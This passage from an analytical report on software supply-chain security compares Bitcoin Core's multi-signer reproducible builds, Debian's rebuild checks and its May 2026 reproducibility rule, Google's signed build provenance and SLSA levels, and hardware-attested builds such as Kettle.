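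According to hebasto's log, the source for version 31.0 last changed on the evening of 15 April 2026 (UTC), and the Windows signatures date from about three o'clock the next morning. hebasto was attaching those signatures to a build on 18 April, and the release was out on 21 April, according to *Bitcoin Core v31.0 Released* (Chow, 2026). The whole sequence took less than six days, so waiting for other builders can have delayed the release by a few days at most. That is a short delay for a program released a few times a year, but a company that updates its software every day would find it harder to accept.

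### Who the builders are

Anyone can take part by submitting a key and an attestation. Version 23.0, from April 2022, had 17 valid signatures, according to a test run that a developer posted in the discussion of theuni (2023), in *contrib*. The signers included Wladimir van der Laan, who had long led the project, and the regular developers Michael Ford, Ava Chow, Hennadii Stepanov and Sjors Provoost. Others used pseudonyms such as "jackielove4u" and "vertion".

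The number changes from version to version because not every builder signs every release, as Hill (2021) explains in *bitcoin.org missing bitcoin core version 22.0*. If the maintainers of version 31.0 kept to their rule, at least six people signed its finished files. Others may have signed only the files that did not yet carry code signatures, as Kaburu says most builders do. Builders can also leave out a platform. Those who don't want to download Apple's development kit attest only to the Linux and Windows versions, so the macOS programs may have fewer signers than the total.

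Newcomers evidently join, since Kaburu's guide explains how to add a key with a first attestation. It also recommends building in a container made from a recipe by Michael Ford, one of the regular builders. This saves newcomers a good deal of trouble, but a fault or backdoor in the recipe would affect everyone who uses it.

### When the hashes disagree

When a builder submits an attestation, a program automatically posts a table comparing its hashes with everyone else's. The table marks files that match and files the builder left out, and Kaburu advises investigating any other result. The release instructions set how many builders must match but have no separate procedure for a builder who doesn't, leaving the builders to find out why.

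The recorded mismatches between builders had mundane causes. During testing of Bitcoin Core 22.0 in 2021, one code signer published hashes that differed from the other builders' because the signer had attached the signatures before tagging them in the public repository. The project then added a warning about this to its instructions.

In July 2025, Bitcoin Core developers discussing an attestation found a problem with SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH, the setting that replaces the current date during a build. Bitcoin Core's scripts normally take its value from the last change to the source, but a value already set on the builder's machine overrides this. The developers had recently added a warning to the script that compiles the program but had overlooked the script that attaches the signatures, which also uses the setting. A builder with a stray value could therefore get the right hashes for the unsigned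 programs and wrong ones for the finished files. willcl-ark proposed adding the same warning to the second script, then tested the change by building the program and posting the hashes of 29 files. Another developer got the same hashes on a machine with an ARM processor. The developers accepted the change the day after willcl-ark proposed it and soon applied it to two older versions they still supported.

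Builders also notice faults unrelated to hashes. In April 2026, a test version of Bitcoin Core 31.0 would not compile. In Bitcoin Core's *[31.x] Fix guix build and rc4* (2026), several builders confirm the failure, try the repair and begin posting hashes for it within a few hours. Later that month, hebasto reported that "MISMATCH" appeared repeatedly when the Windows signatures were attached to version 31.0. The message referred to a checksum in each program's header. The value that the signature protects was correct, and the developers closed the report without finding anything to change.

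So the people who run these builds do check the results, and they find the cause of a difference within days. It is harder to judge from these cases whether they would catch an intruder, because every one was an accident. An attacker who studied the process might well leave Bitcoin Core's builders alone, as Perry hoped, but a lack of attacks could also mean that nobody ever planned one.

### What users check

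When a user opens the Bitcoin Core installer, Windows checks for one valid signature, that of Bitcoin Core Code Signing LLC. It doesn't check whether the volunteer builders agreed. Someone who stole the company's key and took over the website could give users a different program, and Windows would accept it. Only a person who compared the file with the builders' hashes would find out.

The project asks users to make that comparison themselves. Bitcoin Core's *Download* page calls it "optional but highly recommended". The user computes the hash of the downloaded file, looks for it in the published list, picks a few builders to trust, obtains their public keys and checks their signatures on the list. This amounts to a threshold rule that each user sets. If *T* is the set of builders whom the user trusts and *k* is the number who must agree, the user accepts a file *f* when

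|{ *i* ∈ *T* : builder *i* signed a list containing H(*f*) }| ≥ *k*.

The project's rule for uploading has *k* = 6 but no fixed *T*, as any six people will do.

Bitcoin Core deliberately left the choice of *T* to users. Until version 22.0, a single key signed the releases. In *Stop the GPG verification madness* (2022), the user ketominer complained that the new system was almost impossible to automate. The project's list had 56 keys, only 27 of which could be imported from public key servers, and GPG reported failure if any key was missing. ketominer asked for a short list of well-known signers and warned that people were skipping the check because it failed anyway.

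The maintainers refused. One replied that the change was meant to remove the single trusted party, and that an official list would start endless arguments about who belonged on it. Van der Laan added that a stranger's signature is worthless to the user, and that counting such signatures would encourage one person to pose as many people.

That is right in principle, but users in the discussion did what he advised against. One installer for home Bitcoin computers accepted van der Laan's key alone, so it again depended on a single signer. Van der Laan said it was a bad idea to trust one person completely, and that he might not sign every release. The user who had complained wrote a script that counted how often "Good signature" appeared in GPG's output and accepted the download if the count was above ten, regardless of who had signed. Another participant asked what would happen if somebody chose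 "Good signature" as a name.

The project later offered its own script, the subject of theuni's proposal, which lets users name the keys they trust and set the minimum number of signatures. The script makes the check much easier, but in the test run on version 23.0 it approved all 13 downloads even though the user had not marked any of the 17 signers as trusted. By then, two of the 17 keys had expired and a third had been revoked. Users who want the protection that van der Laan described still have to choose their signers, and an untrained user may not know any of the names. In the same discussion as the complaint about GPG, a self-described average user who wanted to run Bitcoin Core on a Mac said they were "completely lost" when looking for a valid key.

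These are a handful of complaints, and nobody can count the users who check, because they do it on their own machines and leave no trace on the website. Given the number of steps, probably no more than a small minority do. Some users cannot check at all, because Bitcoin Core also distributes its program as a Snap, a Linux package format. The programs inside come from the reproducible build, but the Snap tool offers no easy way to look at the contents, and the project does not have the information to help users verify those packages.

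Other people can do some of the checking for users. A reader of Tor's 2015 post suggested that the people likely to rebuild Tor Browser were those who package it for a Linux distribution and those who decide which programs may run on a company's computers. Someone in either role can rebuild the program once and then give thousands of people a file that matches. Those users would have to trust that person to do the check, but they already trust them with the rest of the machine.

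## Rebuilding a whole distribution after publication, as in Debian

Bitcoin Core waits for at least six people to compile one program before each release. Debian, a free operating system, has about 42,000 source packages for eight kinds of processor (Levsen, *bits from the release team (Debian)*, 2026), and could never find six volunteers for each. It therefore checks packages after publishing them. Debian compiles the packages on its own network of build machines, then signs and distributes them. Other computers automatically rebuild the published packages and report which ones match. Since May 2026, failing this check can keep a package out of Debian's next release.

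### Why check after publication

According to the Debian Wiki, an attacker who takes over an official build machine can corrupt a package, but to keep this hidden they would also have to take over every machine that can check it. That means many separate break-ins if the rebuilders are in different countries, belong to different people and use hardware from different manufacturers. Breaking into a developer's laptop also becomes less useful, because a compiled package that doesn't match its source would stand out.

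Checking after publication protects users less than requiring rebuilders to agree before release, because someone who installs an update within the hour may be running a backdoor before any rebuilder has finished. How much this matters depends on how long the attacker needs. A thief who only has to copy one key might finish before the rebuild does, but the SolarWinds intruders needed months inside their victims' networks, and a public mismatch a few days after the first corrupted update could have cut the intrusion short.

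The wiki also describes a stricter arrangement in which developers would upload their source along with the hash of their own build. Debian would accept the package only if an official machine produced the same hash, so every package would have two builders before publication. The current rules require packages in the next release to come from the official build machines, and rebuilders check them after publication.

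### How a rebuild works

A rebuilder needs to know which versions of the compiler, libraries and other tools the official machine used. The official machine writes these into a text file called .buildinfo. Shortened and with invented values, the file for a small program called hello might look like this:

```
Source: hello
Version: 2.10-5
Architecture: amd64
Checksums-Sha256:
 9c41...e7 hello_2.10-5_amd64.deb
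Build-Path: /build/reproducible-path/hello-2.10
Installed-Build-Depends:
 binutils (= 2.44-3), gcc-14 (= 14.2.0-19), libc6-dev (= 2.41-12), ...
Environment:
 SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH="1767225600"
```

Debian's developers designed this file in 2014. According to Reproducible Builds' *History*, they first considered putting the information in the file that accompanies each upload, but Debian does not keep those files. They included the build path because their early attempts to remove paths from compiled programs had failed, and it was easier to have every rebuilder use the same directory.

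A program called rebuilderd manages the rebuilds. Its author, who goes by kpcyrd, began it in 2019, and Arch Linux and Fedora use it too. Levsen describes the sequence for Debian:

1. rebuilderd finds a package on Debian's servers and starts a second program, debrebuild, which reads the .buildinfo file.
2. debrebuild calls two further tools, debootsnap and mmdebstrap. They fetch the listed versions from snapshot.debian.org, an archive of old Debian packages, and set up a small Debian system with them.
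3. A tool called sbuild compiles the source inside that system.
4. rebuilderd compares the result, bit for bit, with the package that Debian distributes.

The restored system is never exactly the same as the original. Debian's release team publishes a list of the differences it expects, including the clock, the processor model, the amount of memory and the order of files. Packages should match despite these differences. Other differences come from gaps in the .buildinfo file. It does not list apt, the program that installs Debian packages, so rebuilders leave apt out by default. In June 2026, version 13 of the compiler GCC failed to rebuild because its build needed apt but the package did not declare it as a dependency.

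A rebuild can fail because the bytes differ, because the build stops with an error, or because there is no record of the original build to work from. ecosyste.ms' *rebuilderd debian buildinfo crawler* describes a tool that gives rebuilderd a dummy link when it can't find a package's .buildinfo file, and rebuilderd then marks the package as unreproducible.

Users can look up the results for their own computers with the program debian-repro-status. In Levsen's example, all but 60 of a machine's 2,268 packages (97.35%) were reproducible. According to Reproducible Builds, the program has been able to query several rebuilders at once since June 2026. It compiles nothing itself, so its results depend on the accuracy of the rebuilders' reports. It also leaves users to decide what to do about the results, whereas an experimental tool, repro-threshold, refuses to install a package unless enough rebuilders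 have confirmed it.

### From 24% to 97%

A developer suggested in 2007 that Debian should require packages to rebuild identically, but few people were enthusiastic. Interest revived in 2013, after Edward Snowden's disclosures about mass surveillance and Tor Browser's success in building Firefox reproducibly. That summer Jérémy Bobbio, known as Lunar, led a session for about thirty people at Debian's annual conference. Lunar's announcement, *Byte-for-byte identical reproducible builds?* (2013), presented reproducible builds as a way to protect Debian from targeted attacks. The group planned to begin with five packages, but soon found that they had to repair Debian's packaging tools before they could make even one reproducible. Lunar made the first repairs in August, and David Suárez ran the first mass rebuild in September.

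| Date | What people tested | Kind of test | Reproducible |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2013 | 5,240 source packages | Test builds | 24% |
| January 2014 | 6,887 source packages | Test builds | 67% |
| November 2014 | 21,448 source packages | Test builds | 61% |
| February 2015 | Debian's main section | Test builds | 83% |
| 2017 release | Debian's main section | Test builds | 93.2% |
| 2023 release | Debian's main section | Test builds | 96.9% |
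| July 2025 | Debian 13, amd64 | Rebuilds of published packages | 96.5% |
| May 2026 | Debian 14 in preparation, amd64 | Rebuilds of published packages | 97.2% |

The method behind these figures changed over time, so they aren't directly comparable. The first two runs varied only the time and the build path, while later ones also varied the file order, user name, machine name and language. Some of the increase in early 2015 came from a change in counting. Until then, a package could count as reproducible only if it used one particular set of packaging tools, because other packages couldn't produce a .buildinfo file.

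The last two rows come from reproduce.debian.net, a service that Levsen presented publicly in November 2024. Unlike the tests in the earlier rows, it compares its rebuilds with the packages that users download. It also copies the official environment instead of deliberately varying it, which some developers regard as an easier test. Gevers, a member of Debian's release team, replies that users care about whether the programs they use can be reproduced.

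In July 2025, according to Levsen, the two methods gave almost the same result for Debian 13 on amd64, the usual type of processor in PCs, with 96.6% of packages reproducible in the stress test and 96.54% in the rebuilds. By the summer of 2026 the results differed more. Reproducible Builds found in its stress test that 95.4% of the packages for Debian 14 were reproducible on amd64, and another 1,256 compiled but came out different. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 97.2% from the rebuilds, because the rebuild figure leaves out packages that are the same for every processor, such as documentation and many Python programs. The rebuild service counts those separately, and 98.3% of them matched.

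Progress on the last unreproducible packages has been slower than Levsen hoped. His slides include a projection of 256 unreproducible packages in Debian 13 and none in a release around 2031. Reproducible Builds' *Overview of released suites* gives 831 for Debian 13 on amd64. Levsen now calls the projection obsolete because it used the old test. He has proposed a goal of no unreproducible packages in the main section of Debian 15, though he expects it to take "a few more years" before everything matches on all eight processor types.

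### The bugs behind the figures

Levsen's May 2026 slides give two very different bug totals. One line lists 4,347 reproducibility bugs fixed, with 262 patches waiting. Another lists 47,362 bugs in 12 years, or about 11 a day. Over the same period, the first total would be about one a day. Both totals also appear in his July 2025 slides, so neither was up to date.

The monthly reports from Reproducible Builds are consistent with the smaller total. The reports for May, June and July 2026 list 26, 21 and 22 bugs, respectively, that contributors filed with patches against Debian packages. At that rate, twelve years would produce a few thousand bugs. The larger number may be a typing error, or it may include packages that failed to compile, since Levsen mentions that constant rebuilding turns up many of those.

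Even the smaller total took a lot of work. Levsen's slides thank more than 150 contributors, not all of whom worked on Debian. But the developers sent most of their fixes to the programs' original authors, so other operating systems that include those programs benefit without repeating the work.

### Security updates match less often

| Packages, May 2026 | amd64: matching (sources that failed) | Any processor: matching (sources that failed) |
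|---|---|---|
| Debian 14, in preparation | 97.2% (512) | 98.3% (419) |
| Debian 13, current release | 95.6% (803) | 91.7% (2,001) |
| Security updates for Debian 13 | 82.7% (15) | 82.9% (17) |
| Proposed updates for Debian 13 | 85.0% (19) | 91.6% (9) |
| Newer programs adapted for Debian 13 | 83.5% (32) | 79.5% (53) |

Levsen's figures for security updates cover only about 87 source packages on amd64, a total implied by the 15 failures and the reproducibility rate of 82.7%. Fixing three or four of the failures would therefore raise the rate by several points.

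The low rate for security updates probably has more to do with which packages need them than with haste. Newer programs that volunteers adapt for the current release match about as rarely, though that work has no deadline. Security flaws tend to turn up in large, complicated programs that many people use, and several of these are hard to reproduce. Since June 2026 the release team has had to make exceptions for the Linux kernel, the Java system OpenJDK, the JavaScript system Node.js and the file-sharing program Samba. The current release is also behind the next one in reproducibility, because Debian changes a release as little as possible once it is out and most fixes go into the next release. Missing .buildinfo files may also account for some failures.

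Debian can release a security update even if a rebuild doesn't match it. This is sensible when the update closes a hole that attackers are already using and the mismatch is probably just a date. But many computers install security updates automatically, so a corrupted build machine can reach users fastest through them, and about one in six of these updates has no matching rebuild.

### The rule of May 2026

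New versions of Debian's packages first go into a branch called unstable. After some days, a program moves them to testing, the branch that will become the next release, unless something blocks them. On 10 May 2026, Paul Gevers announced in *bits from the release team* that "Debian must ship reproducible packages". The day before, the program had started holding back new packages that reproduce.debian.net could not reproduce and existing packages that were no longer reproducible. Linuxiac's *Debian Now Blocks Non-Reproducible Packages from Testing* gives mid-2027 as the expected date of Debian 14, the first release under this rule.

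The rule does not affect packages already in testing whose rebuilds had never matched. The release team says that every package must be reproducible, but it doesn't yet treat these older failures as bugs serious enough to delay the release, and it doesn't remove the packages. Since 2017, Debian's formal policy has been only that packages "should" build reproducibly, and Levsen expects this to become "must" in 2027.

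Developers who can't make a package reproducible may ask for an exception and explain why. The release team can also ignore results for particular processors, and it began by exempting the components of Debian's installer. Debian publishes a file in which Gevers records his decisions, and from June to November 2026 he made exceptions for about sixty package versions. Most exceptions covered a single version. Only the exception for the Linux kernel, made on 27 June with no reason given, was still in force in late November.

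Sixty is a small number beside 42,000, but the list includes some of Debian's most important software. It also has Python, ggml, a library for running AI models, and several versions of GCC, which compiles much of the rest of Debian. Some of the notes beside the entries, such as "waiting for i386; lets ignore" and "still not tested?", suggest that the rebuilders had fallen behind. In November, Gevers let through one compiler component that had stopped matching, noting that a colleague had already waived a different test for it.

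Profile-guided optimization is a harder problem. It relies on a record of a trial run, and two trial runs seldom produce exactly the same record, so the final programs tend to differ. In October, Gevers exempted a set of basic command-line programs, noting that the optimization "needs broader discussion". For a time, the project's stress tests compiled GCC without it. In May 2026, Vagrant Cascadian turned it back on to avoid giving "a false sense of reproducibility".

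Levsen argues that reaching 100% reproducibility is a political decision rather than a technical one. He is largely right about dates and paths, because developers know how to remove them and a rule gives them a reason to. With profile-guided optimization, however, Debian may have to choose between a faster compiler and one that others can check, unless someone finds a way to make the trial runs it depends on repeatable.

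### What the rule leaves unchecked

An attacker could hide a backdoor among the packages that still fail to reproduce. If an intruder corrupted a package that had matched for years, the sudden mismatch would block it from testing and developers would probably look into it. A mismatch in one of the 512 source packages that already failed on amd64 would not stand out. Levsen's list of common causes ends with a miscellaneous group, and he adds that "somewhere in there there might be backdoors". The Debian Wiki calls kernels the ultimate target for malware that hides itself, because a corrupted kernel can conceal what it does from every other program on the machine.

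The decision to block a package also depends on one service, reproduce.debian.net. An intruder who controlled both that service and an official build machine could corrupt a package and then report that it matched. In May 2026 Levsen counted five or six rebuilderd installations for Debian, up from three the previous July. Debian Wiki's *known rebuilderd instances* lists five contacts, including Levsen, and public addresses for four of the services, but the announced rule refers only to his. The release team says it aims to use "at least" reproduce.debian.net, which leaves room for others, and Levsen has asked his audiences to set up more so that they don't have to put all their trust in him.

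A match also shows only that a package was reproducible on the day it was tested. In May 2026 a contributor called cen noticed that Arch Linux's rebuilder listed the search program grep as reproducible, while cen's own rebuilder did not. The build fetched translations from a website, and these had changed between the two tests. cen suggested that rebuilderd should retest matching packages at increasing intervals. Something similar may be happening in Debian, where the share of packages reproduced for Debian 13 on amd64 fell from 96.5% in July 2025 to 95.6% in May 2026, although a few packages will also have changed between those dates.

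The rebuilders do not currently compare the separate packages in which Debian puts its programs' debug information. They also do not check the step before the build, in which a Debian developer turns the original author's code into a source package. Reproducible Builds reported that a newer service called debaudit checks this step.

The reproduce.debian.net service covers Debian's main section, which holds free software, and a section for non-free firmware, the small programs that run inside devices such as network cards. It does not rebuild NVIDIA's CUDA toolkit, which programmers use to run machine learning and other heavy computation on NVIDIA's chips, because Debian keeps the toolkit in a separate section called non-free. There is therefore no result for the rule to act on. The service also leaves out the contrib section, where Debian puts free programs that need CUDA.

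Adding the non-free section would not help much with CUDA. NVIDIA supplies most of the toolkit only in compiled form, and Debian's build mainly unpacks and repackages those files. A matching rebuild would show that Debian had passed on NVIDIA's files unchanged, but not what source code NVIDIA had compiled them from. The same is true of much of the firmware that the service already covers, so a high score for the firmware section is little evidence of what the firmware contains.

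## The case for one well-protected builder with a signed record of the build

Bitcoin Core and Debian both rely on people repeating a build. The alternative is to build each program once, on a well-protected service that signs a record of the build, called provenance. The machines that run the programs then reject any without an acceptable record. Google works this way, and its engineers make the best-developed case for it.

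*Deploying Code*, a chapter by Spradlin, Lodato and colleagues in a Google book on secure systems, compares this design with rebuilding. A company that rebuilds every program before running it doesn't have to trust anyone else, but builds often take minutes or hours, and the decision to run a program often has to be made in milliseconds. Rebuilders can instead build programs in advance and store the results, as Debian's do. Spradlin and colleagues see this as the choice for projects that can't have or don't want a central authority. A company already has one, so it can build each program once and doesn't need to make the build reproducible.

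The time limit rules out rebuilding on demand but not looking up a stored result, which is quick. A better argument for a single builder is that it lets a company protect all its programs now, including those whose builds still vary. The check also runs automatically every time a program starts, whereas Bitcoin Core's users have to check signatures by hand, and probably few do.

### Protecting the builder from its users

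A build service has to run its users' commands, because build scripts can contain almost anything. Spradlin and colleagues call this "remote code execution by design". A malicious script could steal the signing key, falsify the provenance, or tamper with other people's builds.

Their remedy is to divide the service in two. A trusted program called the orchestrator prepares a clean environment, starts the build, and signs the provenance when the build finishes. Users' commands run in a separate environment, such as a sandbox or another machine, that has no access to the signing key.

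The orchestrator should also fetch everything the build needs, using a list the developers declare in advance. A build that can use nothing outside this list is called hermetic. Without this restriction, a script could download a library that is missing from the provenance. Developers also have to name their compiler in the source, where reviewers will see the choice. A hermetic build isn't necessarily reproducible, since its output can still include the build time.

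In simplified form and with invented values, the provenance of a small program might look like this:

```
artifact:      hello, SHA-256 9c41...e7
repository:    example/hello
requested:     branch main
resolved to:   commit a1b2c3d4...
dependency:    libgreet 1.4, SHA-256 77d0...1b
builder:       example-build-service
```

Before running the program, a machine verifies the signature on this record, checks that the hash matches the file, and compares the other entries with a policy. The policy might accept only code from the main branch of example/hello. A matching rebuild can't replace this last step, because it shows that a program came from certain source code but not that anyone approved that source for this purpose.

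An ordinary signature can carry some of this information, but less conveniently. If each of a company's services may run only code from that service's repository, the company needs a separate signing key for every repository and has to trust the build system to pick the right key. With provenance, one key is enough. If someone misconfigures the build system so that it accepts code from anywhere, the record will show that the code came from the wrong repository, and the machine will reject the program.

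The policy also has to cover anything the person requesting the build can change. Spradlin and colleagues give the example of a GCC option that replaces names in the source code and can completely change what a program does.

Google's first version of these checks stored provenance in a database and looked it up by the artifact's hash. This worked badly for empty files, because millions of builds had produced one and they all had the same hash. Developers could get an error that none of 497,129 records met the policy, and the lookup took far longer than the target of a tenth of a second. Spradlin and colleagues now recommend sending the provenance with the artifact.

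### SLSA's levels

Google published a general version of its internal rules in 2021 as SLSA and soon gave it to the Open Source Security Foundation, according to *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain* (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024). SLSA's *Build* page sets out the four build levels in the current version, 1.2.

| Level | What it requires | Threat it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | None |
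| L1 | Provenance, which may be unsigned | Mistakes, such as building a revision that isn't in the official repository |
| L2 | A hosted build service that signs the provenance | Tampering after the build |
| L3 | A hardened service that also isolates builds from one another and keeps the signing key away from build steps | Tampering during the build by insiders, other customers or people with stolen passwords |

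Anyone can forge provenance at L1. At L2, forging it takes a deliberate attack, though possibly an easy one. At L3, an attacker has to exploit a weakness in the build service, which SLSA considers beyond the ability of most adversaries. SLSA intends L3 for most software releases.

None of these levels requires reproducible builds. The belief that the highest level does comes from SLSA's first draft, version 0.1, which had a "SLSA 4" that included reproducible and hermetic builds. The developers left this level out of version 1.0 because they expected parts of it to change. SLSA's *Future directions* page lists the old requirements as ones that "may or may not" belong to a future Build L4. Papers that cite reproducible builds as a current requirement are out of date, and so is a guide from SUSE, a Linux distribution company, to the extent that it treats Level 4 as part of SLSA.

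The current version of SLSA accepts verified reproducible builds, in which two or more independent services confirm the result, as one way to meet its requirements. A well-designed group of builders can satisfy all of them. At L2, a service may produce the signed provenance by reproducing someone else's build.

SLSA rates each build separately, so an L3 program can contain an L0 library. If every library had to reach the program's level first, developers would have to start at the far end of the supply chain, often with the least risky components, and everyone else would have to wait. Rating builds separately is a sensible way to spread a standard, but users can learn little from a program's high rating about the code its developers took from elsewhere.

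### SLSA's objections to rebuilding

SLSA's main objection is that rebuilding does not address threats to source code, dependencies or distribution. That is true of malicious source code and libraries, but a single protected builder would compile them too. Provenance helps after someone discovers a malicious library, because a company can search its records for programs that contain it, but SLSA does not require those records to list every dependency.

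The point about distribution is weaker. Debian's rebuilders compare their results with the packages on its public servers, so they would detect a package that an intruder had replaced there. An altered copy sent to only one user would go undetected unless that user's computer compared hashes.

SLSA also notes that some builds are hard to make reproducible, as Debian found with GCC and the Linux kernel. To have a closed program checked by rebuilding, its owner must either show the source to several outside rebuilders, which SLSA calls unacceptable in many cases, or set up several independent builders in-house, which it calls "likely prohibitively expensive". SolarWinds did set up more than one build environment after its compromise, so the cost is not prohibitive for every company.

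Finally, rebuilders may share a weakness. If they all run the same software, and it has a flaw that a specially written build request can exploit, an attacker can take over all of them. This is a good reason to vary the rebuilders' software, but not to prefer a single builder, which could have the same flaw and would have no independent builds to compare with its output.

### How Google decides what may run

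Google calls its system Binary Authorization for Borg. Borg assigns programs to machines in Google's data centres. Each running program, or job, has a service identity that determines which data it may read. According to Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg*, every service must have a policy that specifies what code may use the service's identity, and changing the policy requires a review.

When someone submits a job, Borg's central controller checks it against the policy before issuing the cryptographic certificate that proves the job's identity. Without the certificate, the job cannot start. This applies even if the person submitting it is authorised to run the service. By default, the policy has three requirements:

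- **Traceable code.** The provenance must link the program to readable source code, which Google keeps for at least 18 months.
- **Submitted code.** The source must come from a specified place in Google's repository, which generally means that an engineer other than its author has reviewed it.
- **Submitted settings.** The job's configuration must go through the same process, because a changed setting could make a reviewed program send its data somewhere else.

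Google checks at least once a day whether running jobs still comply with their policies, and notifies the owner of any that don't. In an emergency, engineers can give a reason and override the check that is made when a job starts. The system then records the code and alerts the service's owners and Google's central security team. Since an attacker could also use the override, Spradlin and colleagues want emergencies to be rare enough for people to investigate each one quickly.

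Google has the largest documented use of the single-builder approach. Lees and Chuvakin (2025) report in *How Google Does It* that Google's Borg system starts more than 4 billion containers, or packaged programs, every week. Many of these must be copies of the same program, so the figure shows how often the checks have to work rather than how many builds Google performs.

The policy lets services without sensitive data follow looser rules, and other services can get permission to do so. Google also considers human review before deployment unsuitable in a few cases, "notably iterative development of machine learning code", and uses other controls there, which it does not describe. A company that adopted this system to protect AI model weights would have to decide whether its researchers' code could read the weights under such an exception. Chaudhuri and colleagues add that model training is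 harder to bring up to the higher SLSA levels than an ordinary build, because it takes a long time, uses a lot of computing power and is difficult to sandbox.

All of this depends on the build service being trustworthy. Google says that the service runs in a locked-down environment, separate from the employees who request builds, and that one build can't influence another or alter the provenance. When a job starts, Google checks the service's signed record but does not repeat the build. This is meant to stop an employee, or someone using an employee's account, from acting alone. Spradlin and colleagues acknowledge that code review doesn't stop several insiders working together. They also say that preventing a build system's own administrators from tampering with it is "the most challenging step", and they leave the details out of their chapter.

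SLSA's *Build Environment track*, a working draft, acknowledges the same gap in the existing build levels, which assume full trust in the build service and do not require anyone to verify the environment in which a build runs. The draft's proposed top level would use special hardware to protect builds from the company that runs the machines.

### Attested builds

A trusted execution environment is a part of a computer whose memory the rest of the machine cannot read. The chip can also sign a statement, called a hardware attestation, about the software it loaded there. In an attested build, the compiler runs inside such an environment and the chip signs the result, so users no longer have to trust the build service's own key.

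Arko and Asad (2026), in *Kettle*, describe a system of this kind for chips from AMD and Intel. A build goes through these steps:

1. The developer names a source version and sends it with a random number, which will show that the result is new.
2. The host machine starts a fresh virtual machine in the trusted execution environment. The chip hashes each component as it loads, from the firmware to Kettle itself.
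3. Kettle fetches the source and its dependencies, checks them against hashes that the developer has already fixed, and runs the project's usual build.
4. Kettle writes a provenance document *P*, in SLSA's format, with the hashes of the inputs and the finished artifacts.
5. The chip signs a report containing the measurement of the loaded software, the hash of *P* and the random number.

The measurement combines the components' hashes in order. If *M* is the measurement so far and the machine loads a component *c*, the new measurement is

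*M*′ = H(*M* ‖ H(*c*)),

where ‖ means that one value follows the other. Changing a component or loading the components in a different order gives a different final measurement.

A user first checks that the chip's signature traces back to AMD or Intel and that the measurement belongs to a known release of Kettle. The user then checks that the hash of the provenance document matches the one in the report, and that the hash of the downloaded program matches the one in the document. These checks do not require the program to be reproducible.

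But the user also needs to know which measurement to expect, and Kettle does rely on reproducible builds for that. Its developers make the whole virtual machine image reproducible, so anyone can rebuild it from public source and calculate the measurement. Arko and Asad write that Hugenroth, Lins, Mayrhofer and Beresford recommended this step for their earlier system but left it for future work. Making one image reproducible for each release of Kettle takes far less work than doing the same for every program that people build with it.

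Arko and Asad do not report how much time or money Kettle adds to a build. Checking the result should take little computation, since it requires one signature check and a few hash comparisons. *Hardware-Attested Nix Builds* (Arni, 2025) describes a similar system at the company garnix, where attested builds were slower and more expensive than ordinary ones, partly because the separate environment for each build took a long time to start. The company did not expect to offer attested builds to all its customers soon, and in May 2026 it announced that it was closing its service.

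Another weakness of Kettle is that it writes the provenance in the same virtual machine that runs the project's build scripts, and the sandbox that would separate them is only planned. Arko and Asad say that Kettle meets SLSA's L3, partly because the program that launches builds runs in a different virtual machine, out of the scripts' reach. However, the measurement covers the software present at startup, so it would not change if a malicious script later took control, and that script could probably get the chip to sign a false record. The system by Hugenroth and colleagues puts the build in an inner sandbox for this reason.

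### The builder's word and the chip maker's

Advocates of rebuilding object that provenance is produced by the same builder whose work it describes. Suppose SolarWinds had published signed provenance for Orion in 2020. If the intruders had controlled only the environment where the compiler ran, using a fresh environment for each build might have removed their tool. If they had controlled the service that wrote the provenance, they could have made it list the clean source code alongside the hash of the corrupted program, and every check would have passed.

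Cascadian and Lamb (2025), in *Never Mind the Checkboxes, Here's Reproducible Builds!*, call central build servers "very juicy targets". They also question who should be trusted to sign software and whether anyone can be trusted forever. Arko and Asad largely agree with them about ordinary provenance, writing that it proves only that "some system made a statement".

Hardware attestation answers part of this objection, because an administrator who takes over the host machine can't alter the build or sign a false report. But users must then trust the chip maker, its signing keys and its firmware. *Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation* (2026) criticises attested builds for this and instead proposes CosmicTurtle, which runs the compiler in a program that produces a short mathematical proof of what it computed. Anyone can then check that a particular compiler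 processed the stated source, without repeating the build or relying on special hardware.

Kettle does not defend against physical attacks on the machine, such as placing a device between the processor and its memory. Arni explains that this matters even if the company doing the build has good locks, because an attacker can buy a machine of the same kind instead of breaking into the company's data centre. Certain attacks can make that machine sign false measurements, and the signature will still trace back to AMD or Intel.

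Arni advises accepting reports only from machines held by organisations one trusts. Arko and Asad's checks cover the software, the type of chip and its firmware, but not who has the machine. Adding Arni's rule would make Kettle considerably safer, but would also bring back some of the trust in the operator that Kettle is supposed to remove. An attested build is still better than an ordinary one against an intruder who breaks in over the network, as the SolarWinds intruders did. It is less convincing against a government that can obtain the hardware or pressure the chip maker.

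### Using provenance and rebuilding together

Rebuilders need to know exactly what to rebuild, and good provenance records this. Debian's .buildinfo files already contain this information, and Spradlin and colleagues recommend them as an example of provenance. Provenance also records the source repository, which was often impossible to find for Python packages with one of Dietrich and White's tools.

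A company could require both kinds of evidence, running a program only if its provenance met the company's policy and at least *k* named rebuilders had obtained the same hash from the source listed in the provenance. An intruder would then have to corrupt the main builder and *k* rebuilders in the same way, or get the malicious code past review. If waiting for the rebuilders took too long, the company could start the program based on its provenance alone and add the rebuilders' results to a later check, like the one Google already runs every day. The company would then find out about a corrupted program, though it might have run for some hours by then.

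The rebuilds can also be attested. Arni recommends building everything twice, either with two different cloud providers or once in the cloud and once on the company's own machines, with AMD chips for one build and Intel chips for the other. A flaw in one maker's chips, or a break-in at one provider, would then affect only one of the results. This works best if the program is reproducible.

Attestation could also make it easier to rebuild closed software. Kettle has an optional mode in which the developer checks the virtual machine's attestation, then sends the source over an encrypted connection that ends inside the machine. The company hosting the machine can't read the source unless it breaks the hardware's protection. Arko and Asad present this as a way to build private code on other people's computers, but a software owner could also use it to let outside companies repeat a build without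 seeing the code. That would ease SLSA's objection about closed source, though those companies' customers would also have to trust the chips.

Programs that can't yet be made reproducible still benefit from a protected builder, which a company can use for them while it works on the rest. If the company discovers that intruders controlled its build service for six months, it can no longer rely on the provenance from that period, because the intruders could have signed it. Spradlin and colleagues suggest using reproducible builds to verify that provenance again. The company can rebuild each reproducible program from the source named in its record and see which ones the intruders changed.

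## Whether the rebuilders are independent and whether their results count

Requiring several builders to agree protects users only if one break-in can't corrupt them all, and only if somebody acts when their results differ.

### How much each extra builder adds

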